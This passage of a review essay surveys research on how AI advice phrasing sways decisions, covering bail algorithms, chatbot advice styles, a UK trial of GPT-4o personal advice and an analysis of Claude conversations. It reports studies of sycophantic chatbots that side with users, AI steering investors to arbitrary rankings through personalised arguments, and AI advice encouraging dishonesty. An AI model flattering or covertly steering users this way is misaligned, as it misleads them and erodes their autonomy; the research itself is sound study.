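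A liberal criterion isn't necessarily a mistake, since the best one depends on how common violence is and how bad each error would be. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the standard rule and treats over-reliance on AI as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. If only the costs of errors matter, the operator should call the police when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a violent man as from a harmless one:

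β = (share of harmless men ÷ share of violent men) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If violent and nonviolent men are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, β is 1 and the best criterion is 0. If instead only one man in five were violent, β would be 4, and an operator with a sensitivity of 1.68 should raise the criterion to about 0.8.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to compare AI systems that recommend with systems that help people explore the evidence. Their 290 British participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, which included misleading words that seemed to fit. The AI was right 70% of the time. A control group worked without it. A second group saw only a recommendation, a third saw one with an explanation, and a fourth saw one with tools for exploring other interpretations.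 A fifth group explored the evidence and the uncertainty without a recommendation.

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But all three groups that saw recommendations had a more liberal criterion than the control group, by 0.19 with the plain recommendation, 0.34 with the explanation and 0.21 with the exploration tools. The group that only explored had a criterion 0.09 lower than the control group's, which wasn't a significant difference.

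The shift that Benk and Miller describe as a hidden bias may not have been harmful. They estimated the starting criterion at 1.16, which is very conservative, so the recommendations made people less reluctant, but not eager, to say that a theme was present. If themes were present about half the time and both errors were equally bad, the shift would have moved people closer to the best criterion. In a criminal investigation, where a false alarm could mean accusing an innocent person, the same shift would be much more worrying.

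The difference between recommending and exploring is also uncertain. Only one of the two groups differed significantly from the controls, but the gap of 0.10 between them could be due to chance. People who only explored also spent much longer on each puzzle, an average of 48.5 seconds against 28.9 for those who saw a plain recommendation, which may have made them more careful.

Participants who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on where they set the criterion. Benk and Miller infer that expertise does not protect against the shift. This fits the result of the hotline experiment, where clinicians followed biased recommendations despite their training. However, the word puzzle participants were members of the public, and skill at word puzzles isn't much like a forensic analyst's expertise.

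### The cost of departing from a recommendation

People could lower their criterion because they sensibly treat a recommendation as evidence. But a recommendation may also influence people who learn nothing from it.

One reason is that it saves effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work the problem out. If a right answer gains γ, a wrong one loses β (a different β from the one above) and thinking costs λ, it is rational to accept the AI's answer whenever

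AI's accuracy ≥ person's accuracy − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and thinking loses 0.2. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should accept answers from an AI that is right only 70% of the time. If the AI gives information without a recommendation, the person can't accept lower accuracy to avoid thinking, since they still have to work out what to do with the information.

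A second reason is that going against advice can make a mistake more costly. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who must jail or release a defendant before trial. Jailing someone who would have behaved well has a cost, c₁, and releasing someone who goes on to offend or misses court has another, c₂. The judge should release the defendant if the probability of trouble is no higher than

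c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

If c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 3, the threshold is 25%. Suppose an algorithm recommends jail, and a release that goes wrong against its advice would bring the judge 2 extra points of bad publicity. The threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 3 + 2), or about 17%, although the judge has learned nothing that justifies lowering it. A defendant with a 20% chance of causing trouble now goes to jail, even if the judge's 20% estimate already accounts for the algorithm's opinion.

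McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why a bad result may be worse for someone who went against a recommendation. The first is institutional, such as an audit or public criticism. The second is *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind a loss more than one welcomes an equal gain. If people treat the recommended option as the reference point, a bad result from the other option feels like a loss. This second reason could also apply to someone using a chatbot alone. If a user reads "I'd skip it", goes to the wedding anyway and has a miserable weekend, they may regret the expense more than if they had never asked.

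As a remedy, McLaughlin and Spiess propose that algorithms make recommendations less often. In their model, a judge who gets the answer "don't know" can tell that the case is borderline and is free to use what they learned in court. Removing the word "recommend" might not be enough, because in the model information can have the same effect if people can tell which option it favours. For example, a doctor may read a high risk score as a recommendation to run a test, and the model then predicts the same excessive caution.

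### Bail decisions in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines a case where a recommendation was added to information that was already available. Since the spring of 2011, Kentucky had scored defendants from 0 to 24 on a fixed checklist of items such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. Officials could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above). In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and didn't change how the state calculated the scores.

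If recommendations influence judges only by giving them information, the law should not have affected judges who already knew the risk levels. Albright compared defendants who got the new recommendation with high-risk defendants who didn't, and defendants just below the risk cut-off with those just above it. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants overall.

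Some of that rise occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had previously been optional, so the information was new to some judges as well. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase in release without money bail to the recommendation, for defendants near the cut-off. If judges had been releasing 30 in every 100 such defendants without money bail, they would now release 39 to 42. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants who judges could see were low risk without any algorithm, because they faced only misdemeanour charges and had none of the checklist's main risk factors.

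Judges could override the recommendation by saying a few words to an official over the phone, such as "flight risk". Albright argues that they often didn't because the recommendation reduced their liability. In an interview for McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), Albright said that some of the blame for a lenient choice could now go to the legislature. In the earlier example, if this protection cut the penalty for a bad release from 3 points to 2, the judge would accept a risk of up to 33% instead of 25%.

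This is the closest thing to permission in these experiments. Judges had always been free to release people without money bail, so the law gave them no new freedom, but it made their existing freedom less risky for them to use. A user who wants to hear "it's okay to skip it" may similarly want someone to share the blame if the cousin is hurt. The comparison is limited because a legislature has real authority over the courts and can take criticism on a judge's behalf, while an assistant can't face the family for the user.

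Evidence from elections supports the idea that exposure to blame matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. A judge who ignores the algorithm and is wrong risks more when an election is near, even though the algorithm is no more accurate then.

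However, a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Albright's result is compatible with this, because it concerns the first bail decision and later events also affect who stays in jail. But the brief's findings are a reason not to expect a large change in what happens to people just because a recommendation changes the first decision about them.

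### When recommending helps and when it harms

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection to the advice itself, so that accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. Its formula for the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser implies that, if the two make independent errors, the advice changes the person's accuracy by

(1 − p) × a × h − p × (1 − a) × f

Here p is the person's accuracy without advice, and a is the AI's accuracy. When the person and the AI disagree, h is how often the person accepts correct advice, and f is how often they accept wrong advice. The first term counts mistakes that the advice corrects, and the second counts right answers that the person changes to wrong ones because of the advice.

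Suppose someone is right 70% of the time and, when they disagree with an AI's advice, accepts it 60% of the time if it is correct and 40% of the time if it is wrong. An AI that is right 80% of the time would raise their accuracy by about 9 percentage points, but one that is right half the time would lower it by 5. If more forceful wording made the person readier to accept any advice, those acceptance rates might rise to 90% and 77%, even though the person could tell good advice from bad only about as well as before. The better AI would then raise accuracy by 11 points instead of 9, while the worse one would lower it by 13 instead of 5, so in this example forceful wording does more harm with the worse AI than good with the better one.

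This may be why the hotline and sepsis results seem to conflict. People in the hotline experiment had to accept or reject the AI's advice, and the AI's weaker influence protected them from its bias. The sepsis advice was also poor, but the physicians knew enough to use part of it. The formula leaves out this adaptation, so it understates how much an expert can gain from a mediocre recommendation.

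What the person and the AI each know also matters. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) describes a hiring game in which only the algorithm saw an applicant's personality type and only the participant saw the role. Participants did better with recommendations designed to complement what they knew than with recommendations based only on the algorithm's best predictions. With the complementary recommendations, they also did better than either the algorithm or people working alone. An assistant can't easily design recommendations this way when it hasn't heard the user's main considerations, and its recommendation may then replace the user's better-informed reasons with worse ones.

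Giving information isn't automatically safer than giving a recommendation. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) point out that extra information can confuse people or lead them to rely too much on the AI, and they trained a system to show it only when it is likely to reduce errors. Their user studies suggest that people may follow an AI's prediction less when it appears automatically than when they ask for it. People who use an assistant have nearly always asked for its answer, so experiments that show advice unprompted may understate how much an assistant's advice influences them.

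Another option is to keep the recommendation but help people resist it when it is wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that people picked up less of an AI's bias after being warned that the AI could make mistakes. In the formula, a warning helps if it lowers f by more than it lowers h, after allowing for how often the AI is right. A warning that made people equally suspicious of all advice would work like the flags in the hotline experiment. It would protect people from a bad adviser but also make them less likely to follow a good one.

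These calculations require a right answer, and whether to go to a cousin's wedding may not have one. An assistant may still know more than the user about some of the facts, such as whether a cheaper flight exists or whether a medicine is safe with champagne, and its recommendation can correct a mistake about them. If the recommendation rests instead on how much the cousin ought to matter, there is no mistake to correct, but the user may still find it hard to ignore.

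## Experiments with chatbots that advise on personal matters

Researchers who study chatbots that advise on personal matters seldom score people's decisions, because there is often no right answer. They ask people whether they felt pushed around and what they intend to do, or ask a few weeks later what they did. Some of these experiments vary how forcefully the chatbot speaks, while others vary whether it agrees with the user or how much it knows about them. None directly compares permission, recommendation and information phrasings.

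### Blunt and polite corrections

Suppose someone with high blood pressure has resolved to eat better, then tells a chatbot that they are thinking of having fries and a Coke. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people in the United States to act out scenes like this with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Each participant imagined two situations, one about their own diet, sleep or spending and one about travel, saving water or voting. The chatbot always tried to talk them out of their plan, in one of three styles:

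- Direct: "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese", followed by what to eat instead.
- Polite: "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal", with a few suggestions.
- *Verbal leakage*, in which the chatbot seems to let a criticism slip and then softens it: "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle", followed by a gentle suggestion.

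All three styles recommend the same change, so the experiment compares directive wording with gentler recommendations. The first four rows of the table are average ratings on seven-point scales. The last two come from participants' written answers, which one researcher sorted without knowing which style each person had seen.

| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
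| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Not affected by the advice | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Intended to follow the advice | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The polite chatbot angered people less and persuaded them more than either of the others. But several participants found it bland, and one said they would probably forget its message. Cox and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between provoking people and boring them. The evidence for boredom is weaker than the evidence for reactance. It comes from the comments and the low surprise ratings, and participants rated the three styles equally on whether the message had grabbed their attention and made them stop and think.

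In some comments about the direct chatbot, participants separated the two kinds of authority. One wanted to stay up watching television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct", accepting that the chatbot knew better but denying that it had any business telling them what to do. Another, whom the chatbot had urged to vote, objected that "it had no place in pushing me to vote or not". A third would rely on the advice without deferring to it, and would probably vote after all because the message had reminded them that voting mattered, not because the chatbot had "ordered" them to.

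The verbal leakage results suggest that vocabulary alone is a poor guide to how forceful a message seems. Those messages usually ended with something like "maybe you'd enjoy a fresh salad", which is as gentle as anything the polite chatbot said. Yet people found them as threatening as the direct ones. An assistant could avoid "should" and "must" and still seem bossy if it sounds disapproving.

The direct chatbot also gave fewer reasons. Its instructions stated that reasoning was unnecessary, while the other two chatbots could explain their advice. One polite message, for example, called the healthier meal "delightful and nourishing". So people may have resisted the direct advice partly because it came without a reason. Cox and colleagues reply that participants' comments were about style, not content, but people can't easily comment on a reason they never saw. The test on intentions also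 counted each person's two answers as if they came from different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

Participants in this experiment had not asked for a chatbot that told them what to do. Cox and colleagues cite research in which people who expected an assertive machine resisted its commands less, and they suggest letting users choose between a "coach-like" and an "assistant-like" manner when they first set up a chatbot. Hobbes thought that a promise to follow advice could turn it into a command, and choosing the coach-like manner is something like making that promise. The same "you should not" might then annoy the user much less.

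Cox and colleagues also mention a study by Metzger and colleagues, who found that people put more trust in chatbots that communicated more authoritatively. This needn't conflict with the results on reactance, because a chatbot can sound authoritative without giving orders.

### Advice people wanted to hear

*Enhancing AI Conversational Agents for Effective Advice-Giving* (Hashemi, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, reports no detectable difference between direct and indirect advice. Participants imagined asking a travel chatbot whether a particular season was a good time to visit a destination. The chatbot said yes or no, either directly or indirectly. People were more willing to follow the advice when it matched what they wanted, though this explained only about 3% of the variation in their answers. The average effect of directness was almost exactly zero (p = 0.98).

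That null result is uncertain. The thesis gives the sample as 452 people in one place and 175 in another, but its test statistics imply about 154. With 154 people, the data are compatible with an effect of roughly a third of a standard deviation in either direction. Directness also had no significant effect on reactance (p = 0.11), although the thesis concludes at one point that direct speech increases resistance.

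The effect of agreement comes partly from the question itself. Someone who wants to travel in May can follow the advice that May is fine without changing their plans, but has to give something up if told that May is a bad idea. Answering "yes" to "is May all right?" is also close to telling someone who wants to eat after eight "yes, you can." The "yes" may have worked as permission, as welcome information or simply as agreement, and the experiment can't separate these.

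In another experiment, with 452 people, Hashemi found that formal language made participants more willing to follow a chatbot's advice, while dressing its avatar in a suit instead of a hoodie did not. Hashemi suggests that formal language sounds authoritative and credible, but the experiment measured politeness, not authority. Participants thought the formal chatbot imposed on them less, and those who felt less imposed on also showed less reactance. Formal language may therefore have helped by making the chatbot seem less intrusive, which is almost the opposite of asserting authority.

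### What people did in the following weeks

These experiments measured intentions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a much larger trial and went back to ask people what they had done. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, describe 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, who each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most chose a problem from their own lives, concerning health, work or relationships. The researchers varied three parts of the model's hidden instructions:

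- Safety: a brief instruction to keep the user safe, or a long list of good professional practice.
- Actionability: freedom to give any kind of advice, or an instruction to suggest specific steps, such as avoiding coffee for a few hours before bed.
- Personalisation: whether the model could see the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers.

Combining these in every possible way gave eight versions of the chatbot. A ninth group talked about hobbies or interests with a chatbot that had no special instructions about advice.

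Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. The chatbot gave the hobby group plenty of suggestions too, so the gap of 16 percentage points compares advice about problems with advice about hobbies. Someone with back pain has more reason to try something new than someone who enjoys chess. The trial doesn't show how many of these people would have taken the same steps without a chatbot.

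Still, the overall rate is striking, especially because the researchers had told everyone to treat the advice with caution. People were not noticeably more careful when more was at stake. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

Of the three changes, only personalisation reliably affected whether users followed the chatbot's suggestions, raising the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 8 percentage points. Users may have granted more authority to a chatbot that seemed to know them, but personalised suggestions may also have been easier to carry out. For a night-shift worker, a walk before work is more practical than a walk at lunchtime.

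The actionable instructions made no reliable difference, but the trial is weak evidence about whether people follow firm recommendations more than loose ones. The instructions hardly changed how much advice people got. They raised the share of the chatbot's messages that contained advice by an estimated 2 percentage points, although they made the average message about 42 words longer. They also changed the chatbot's role, since the general version told the model to engage with users as a good friend would, while the actionable version told it to act like a skilled counsellor, therapist or physician.

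We also don't know whether the actionable chatbot was more directive. The researchers used another AI system to identify advice in the transcripts, and they instructed it to count both "you should" and "you might want to" as advice. The measure therefore can't show whether a physician's manner led the chatbot to say "you should" more often or to hedge more carefully.

Finally, participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice. Someone who tried one suggestion out of ten could truthfully say yes, as could someone who tried all ten. Some may have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped to hear it. A measure like this could easily hide a difference in how faithfully people followed firm and loose advice.

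The safety instructions are in some ways a better test of autonomy, because they included one to "always make decisions collaboratively with the user, not forcing any decisions on them". People followed these chatbots' advice about as often as the others', so a more collaborative manner doesn't seem to have reduced the chatbot's influence much. However, this was only one of about fifteen instructions, and nobody checked whether users noticed the difference.

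It is unclear whether these participants deferred to the chatbot, because Luettgau and colleagues didn't ask whether they thought it knew better or had any say in their lives. Participants were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which doesn't fit the idea that they only wanted approval for existing plans. However, an exploratory analysis linked more flattering chatbots with a greater tendency to follow their advice. Both findings are correlations, and users shape what a chatbot says to them, so neither can establish why people acted.

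Following the advice left people no better off than chatting about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed advice reported more improvement than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps those who were ready to make changes were more likely both to act and to feel better.

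The trial doesn't support the idea that people followed the chatbot's advice because doing so improved their lives. The advice may still have been useful, since a person can make a good decision, such as seeing a dentist, without feeling happier.

### The missing experiment on permission

No published experiment appears to test the effect of permission phrasing alone when an AI assistant uses it. Such an experiment could compare three versions of the same reply about the cousin's wedding, one ending with "so it's okay to skip it", one with "so I'd skip it" and one with neither. The closest studies involve chatbots that tell users they were in the right, and AI advice that encourages people to cheat.

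*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments comparing AI responses that side with the user and responses that don't. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post about a dispute. Other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and participants read an AI response that either agreed with that judgment or took the writer's side. In the second, 800 people talked to GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. Hidden instructions told the model to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

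The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the agreeing AI than with the disagreeing one. The first two rows are in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

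Willingness to repair the relationship meant agreeing that one should apologise, do something to make things better or change one's behaviour. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because the AI could not change what they already knew about the other person.

When an assistant says "You weren't wrong to leave her out," it is agreeing with the user, not giving permission. It is judging a past action, and the user can dispute that judgment by pointing to facts, such as a promise to invite her. To give permission, the assistant would have to say what the user may do next, and so claim the power to lift a restriction.

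A judgement that the user did nothing wrong is about the past, but it implies that they don't need to apologise, which is very much like permission. The fall in people's willingness to apologise may therefore resemble the effect of an assistant saying "you don't have to apologise", which is about the future. A researcher could compare "you did nothing wrong" with "you don't have to apologise". If the second had the same effect on apologies but made people more likely to ask the assistant's permission next time, permission would have an effect that agreement doesn't.

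The experiments also had no neutral AI, so we can't tell whether the agreeing chatbot made people less willing to apologise or the disagreeing one made them more willing. Being told for eight rounds that their behaviour was morally unacceptable might well have led some people to apologise. The agreeing chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person or their perspective, so its users got less information as well as less criticism.

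Part of the first experiment varied the wording while keeping the content the same. Half the responses had the warm, casual tone of a close friend, and half sounded more like a machine. In these disputes, the AI's conclusion mattered much more than its tone. Tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends, though it had small effects on how moral they thought the AI was and whether they would use it again.

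The trust results suggest how agreement could raise an AI's perceived authority. People thought the agreeing AI was more capable and had more integrity, and they described it as objective or fair about as often as people described the disagreeing one that way. They seem to have taken its support as an independent opinion. Someone who hopes to skip a wedding and hears "it's okay to skip it" could do the same, and trust the assistant more because its answer was welcome, whether or not they thought they needed its permission.

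The second substitute is a 2024 study of lying for money, *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, in which Margarita Leib and colleagues had people roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting a higher number. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether an AI or a person had written it, but advice that encouraged honesty did not make them more honest. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made no difference.

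We would expect this pattern if participants who were tempted to cheat used the dishonest advice as an excuse, while those who planned to be honest had no need for one. But the advice recommended lying rather than just allowing it, so some people may have been persuaded by its arguments or concluded that cheating was normal in this game. Telling participants only that "it's fine to report a higher number" would be closer to giving permission. Even then, it would be hard to rule out that people simply agreed with the advice, since nearly everyone had a reason to want more money.

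To separate the effect of permission from that of agreement, researchers would need participants who want different things. Suppose half lean towards skipping the wedding and half towards going, and everyone reads "it's okay to skip it". The reply gives both halves permission but agrees only with the first. If only the first half thought the assistant had a say in the matter, agreement would probably explain the effect. If both halves did, the permission itself would be the likelier cause.

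Such an experiment could also measure whom participants blame if things go badly. People may want permission partly so that they can share the responsibility, as Kentucky's judges could once the law recommended release. Hashemi's third experiment, in which 120 people chose between two investments after reading a chatbot's advice, gives some reason to doubt that permission has this effect. Participants who chose the option they had initially preferred held the chatbot less responsible for the result than participants who had changed their minds. A user who already wanted to skip the wedding might likewise feel little relief at having had the assistant's permission if the cousin stops calling. However, Hashemi's participants were grouped by their own choices, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

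### Matching the user's style or circumstances

An assistant can also adapt its wording to the person it is talking to. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested two ways of doing this with 240 American investors. Participants ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. As with the wedding, there was no single correct answer, because the researchers chose stocks that investors could reasonably rank in any order. They assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for in advance, regardless of what the participant thought.

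For half the participants, the AI matched its style to their personality, for example by sounding bold and enthusiastic with extraverts. For an independently chosen half, it tied its arguments to their circumstances, such as their job, income, age or household. The evidence about the stocks was the same in all conditions.

People who heard arguments tied to their circumstances were more likely to change their ranking (59.2%, compared with 35.0% of the others) and tended to move further towards the AI's ranking. Matching the style made less difference (53.3% against 40.8%), and the gap was no longer significant once Rahman and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Neither kind of personalisation detectably affected how likely people said they were to invest in each stock, so their new rankings may not have led to different purchases.

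The researchers assigned the AI's rankings in rotation, so participants who heard about their own circumstances did not get a ranking that suited them any better than it suited anyone else. In the UK trial, personalised suggestions may have fitted people's lives better, but here only the arguments were tailored to them. "You're a nurse with two children, so steady growth matters" sounds like a reason that applies to you, even if the AI would have given another personal reason for the opposite ranking. People who found it convincing may have believed that they were weighing reasons for themselves and not deferring to the AI.

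Assertive wording may still have an effect despite the weak result for style. The AI became bolder with some people and more reserved with others, depending on their personalities, so any general effect of boldness could have cancelled out. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work by Ruijten in which a dominant style made an AI system more persuasive but less likeable. Matching the system's style to the user's personality made people think better of the system but didn't persuade them more.

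Participants' decisions changed without any detectable change in their opinion of the AI. Personalised arguments didn't make them rate it as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct, although they did report that it had influenced them more. Participants who started furthest from the AI's ranking moved furthest towards it, partly because they had more room to move, yet they rated its ranking as less correct than other participants did. Trust ratings alone would therefore have missed the influence, and using the changed rankings to measure perceived authority might have exaggerated it.

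In every version, the AI reminded participants from time to time that the decision was theirs. Nearly half of them still changed their ranking, and the reminders clearly didn't prevent the AI from steering people towards an arbitrary one. Because every participant received the reminders, we can't tell whether they made people more independent or more receptive. Research on the "but you are free" technique suggests that the second is possible.

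### Assistants that sometimes decline to advise

To avoid steering people, an assistant could refuse to recommend anything. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied what happens when an AI does this some of the time. They asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions, on subjects such as credit cards, debt and retirement. Each question had two good answers and several poor ones. One group got advice every time. The other group had read that the AI would advise only when its input would be beneficial, and on two of the middle four questions the AI displayed "No advice available." Both groups then got advice on the last two questions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the answer the AI recommended.

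The results depended on how much people thought they knew. Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance of the later advice was 53.3% with the AI that sometimes abstained and 38.2% with the AI that always advised. Among everyone else, it was 68.1% with the AI that sometimes abstained and 73.4% with the one that always advised, a difference that could be chance. Participants' actual accuracy on the questions didn't predict how they responded to the abstentions.

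The AI's abstentions seem to have preserved the confident users' interest in advice without increasing it much. When their first answer was poor, confident users in the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first abstention (61% and 57%). Afterwards, the rate was 67% for those whose AI sometimes abstained and 41% for those who kept getting advice.

Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires confident people because they have to compare each recommendation with their own view. Those whose AI sometimes abstained reported less mental effort than those who always got advice (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that the difference in effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance differed.

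The comparison group may also have had a reason to lose patience with their AI. When the other group's AI abstained, theirs recommended one of the two good answers, which meant suggesting a pointless change to anyone who had already chosen the other. The researchers found no sign that people who faced more disagreement accepted less advice later, but with so few confident participants in each group, they could have missed a modest effect.

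Confident participants who used the abstaining AI followed more of its recommendations than those who got constant advice, even though they had no more faith in them. An assistant that gives advice less often can apparently have more influence over some users.

It is unclear how this result applies to decisions about family or health. Most people know more about their own cousins than an assistant does, so they might respond like the confident investors and take its advice on air fares more readily if it gave no opinion on whether to visit. A user who is lost and asks for help may feel abandoned instead. "No advice available" is also unusually blunt. The experiment didn't test a reply such as "I can't tell you how much this friendship matters, but I can tell you what the flights cost", which would withhold a recommendation and still be useful.

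## What conversations with deployed assistants show

In most of the experiments, researchers chose the problem, the question or the assistant's instructions. Outside experiments, people decide what to ask an assistant and how to phrase it, and a few ask its permission to eat or go to bed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

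The researchers looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead the user to believe something false, adopt value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. The study describes how users addressed the assistant, and its appendices set out how the researchers treated wording such as "you should", but it wasn't designed to compare phrasings.

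### Sorting conversations that nobody read

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as routine coding help. This left about 110,000, or 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on seven scales and described the behaviour behind the ratings. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The short phrases in quotation marks in these summaries illustrate how users talked and aren't exact quotations.

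To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations that users had sent to Anthropic as feedback. Opus's rating matched the person's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds because, with only four levels, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". In a separate check, Haiku discarded 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

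### Users who place the assistant above themselves

One of the seven scales measured *authority projection*, the extent to which a user treats the AI as an authority above them, and not as a tool or an equal. These are the four levels, with examples from the study:

| Level | How the user treats the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or an equal | "That's an interesting take, but I disagree" |
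| Mild | As an authority on some subjects | "You're the expert on this" |
| Moderate | As having better judgement than the user | "You know better than me" |
| Severe | As a master, parent or god | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

The scale combines the two kinds of authority. A user who says "You're the expert on this" grants the assistant epistemic authority, while one who says "I await your commands", another of the study's examples of a severe case, grants it deontic authority. On the scale, deontic authority counts as a stronger form of epistemic authority, although a user can grant either without the other.

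Anthropic's summary of the study puts severe authority projection at about 1 in 3,900 conversations, which would be roughly 385 in the sample. Even a small error rate matters for something this rare. If Opus had wrongly rated one in every thousand of the 110,000 conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for more than a quarter of the 385. Opus certainly made some mistakes. It had instructions to rate conversations as "none" when the user played the superior and the AI the servant, which is the reverse of authority projection, but this was the second most common arrangement among the 539 conversations it rated moderate or severe.

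The scale also misses deference that users show without stating it. Opus was supposed to ignore questions such as "Is this okay?", however often the user asked them, unless the user also said that the AI's judgement was superior. Someone who asked Claude's permission to snack every night but never called its judgement superior would score "none". The 1 in 3,900 is therefore an estimate of how often people state their deference, and the number who defer could be much higher.

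People who say they will defer to an assistant don't always do so. One group of users told Claude things like "your decisions are ORDERS" and gave it titles such as "Sensei" and "boss". Yet many corrected its errors, and some occasionally pushed back on its recommendations.

### Two ways of asking "can I?"

Some users clearly offered the assistant authority before it had said anything, by asking its permission. In one group of severe cases, users called Claude "Master", "daddy" or "owner" and asked "can I", "may I" and "do you approve" about eating, sleeping, money and relationships. They also asked it to "command" or "punish" them. Some did this for more than a hundred exchanges. In another group, users addressed Claude as a goddess or an archangel and asked things like "may I sleep now".

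Some of this may have been creative role play, which the summary of a closely related group mentions. A person who asks "may I?" as part of a game is still free to go to bed without permission.

A group of users who were preoccupied with their health also asked "can I" questions. They consulted Claude several times a day, often at unusual hours, with questions such as "can I eat this" and "should I call 911". Someone who has just sent Claude their pulse and a photograph of a rash probably wants to know whether the food is safe, though the study's summary describes these users as asking permission. They treated Claude as a doctor, so the authority they gave it was mainly epistemic. Opus rated them for dependency.

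Users type "can I" both to ask permission and to ask whether something is harmful, so a researcher who searched transcripts for the phrase would count the two requests together. The surrounding conversation helps distinguish them fairly well. For example, a user who calls the assistant "Master" is asking permission, while a user who lists symptoms is asking about harm. But most people who type "Can I eat after eight?" give neither clue.

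For authority projection, the summaries also leave out Claude's replies, so we can't tell whether "yes, you can" led people to ask permission again, or whether "that's up to you" discouraged them.

### Authority, false beliefs and regret

Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since children reasonably defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. They therefore looked for signs that something had gone wrong. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, they found a user who had come to believe something false because of Claude, and in about 1 in 5,600, they found a user who had done something because of Claude and regretted it.

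Among conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, these signs were more common when authority projection was higher. They were most strongly associated with authority projection and emotional attachment to the AI, followed by dependency and vulnerability.

This is what we would expect if deference led people to act against their own values, but there are other explanations. Most of the signs concerned false beliefs, not regretted actions, and Opus could detect either kind only if the user mentioned it. People who tell an assistant "you know better than me" may also be more likely to come back and say "I did what you said and now she won't speak to me". Opus would miss both the deference and any regret in someone who deferred just as much but said little. Long conversations also give users more chances to express both.

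Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential varied widely with the subject of the conversation. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows closer to 9.5%), about 5% of those about healthcare and wellness, and less than 1% of those about software development. A question about missing a cousin's wedding falls under relationships and lifestyle, the category with the highest rate.

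### "You should" as a warning sign

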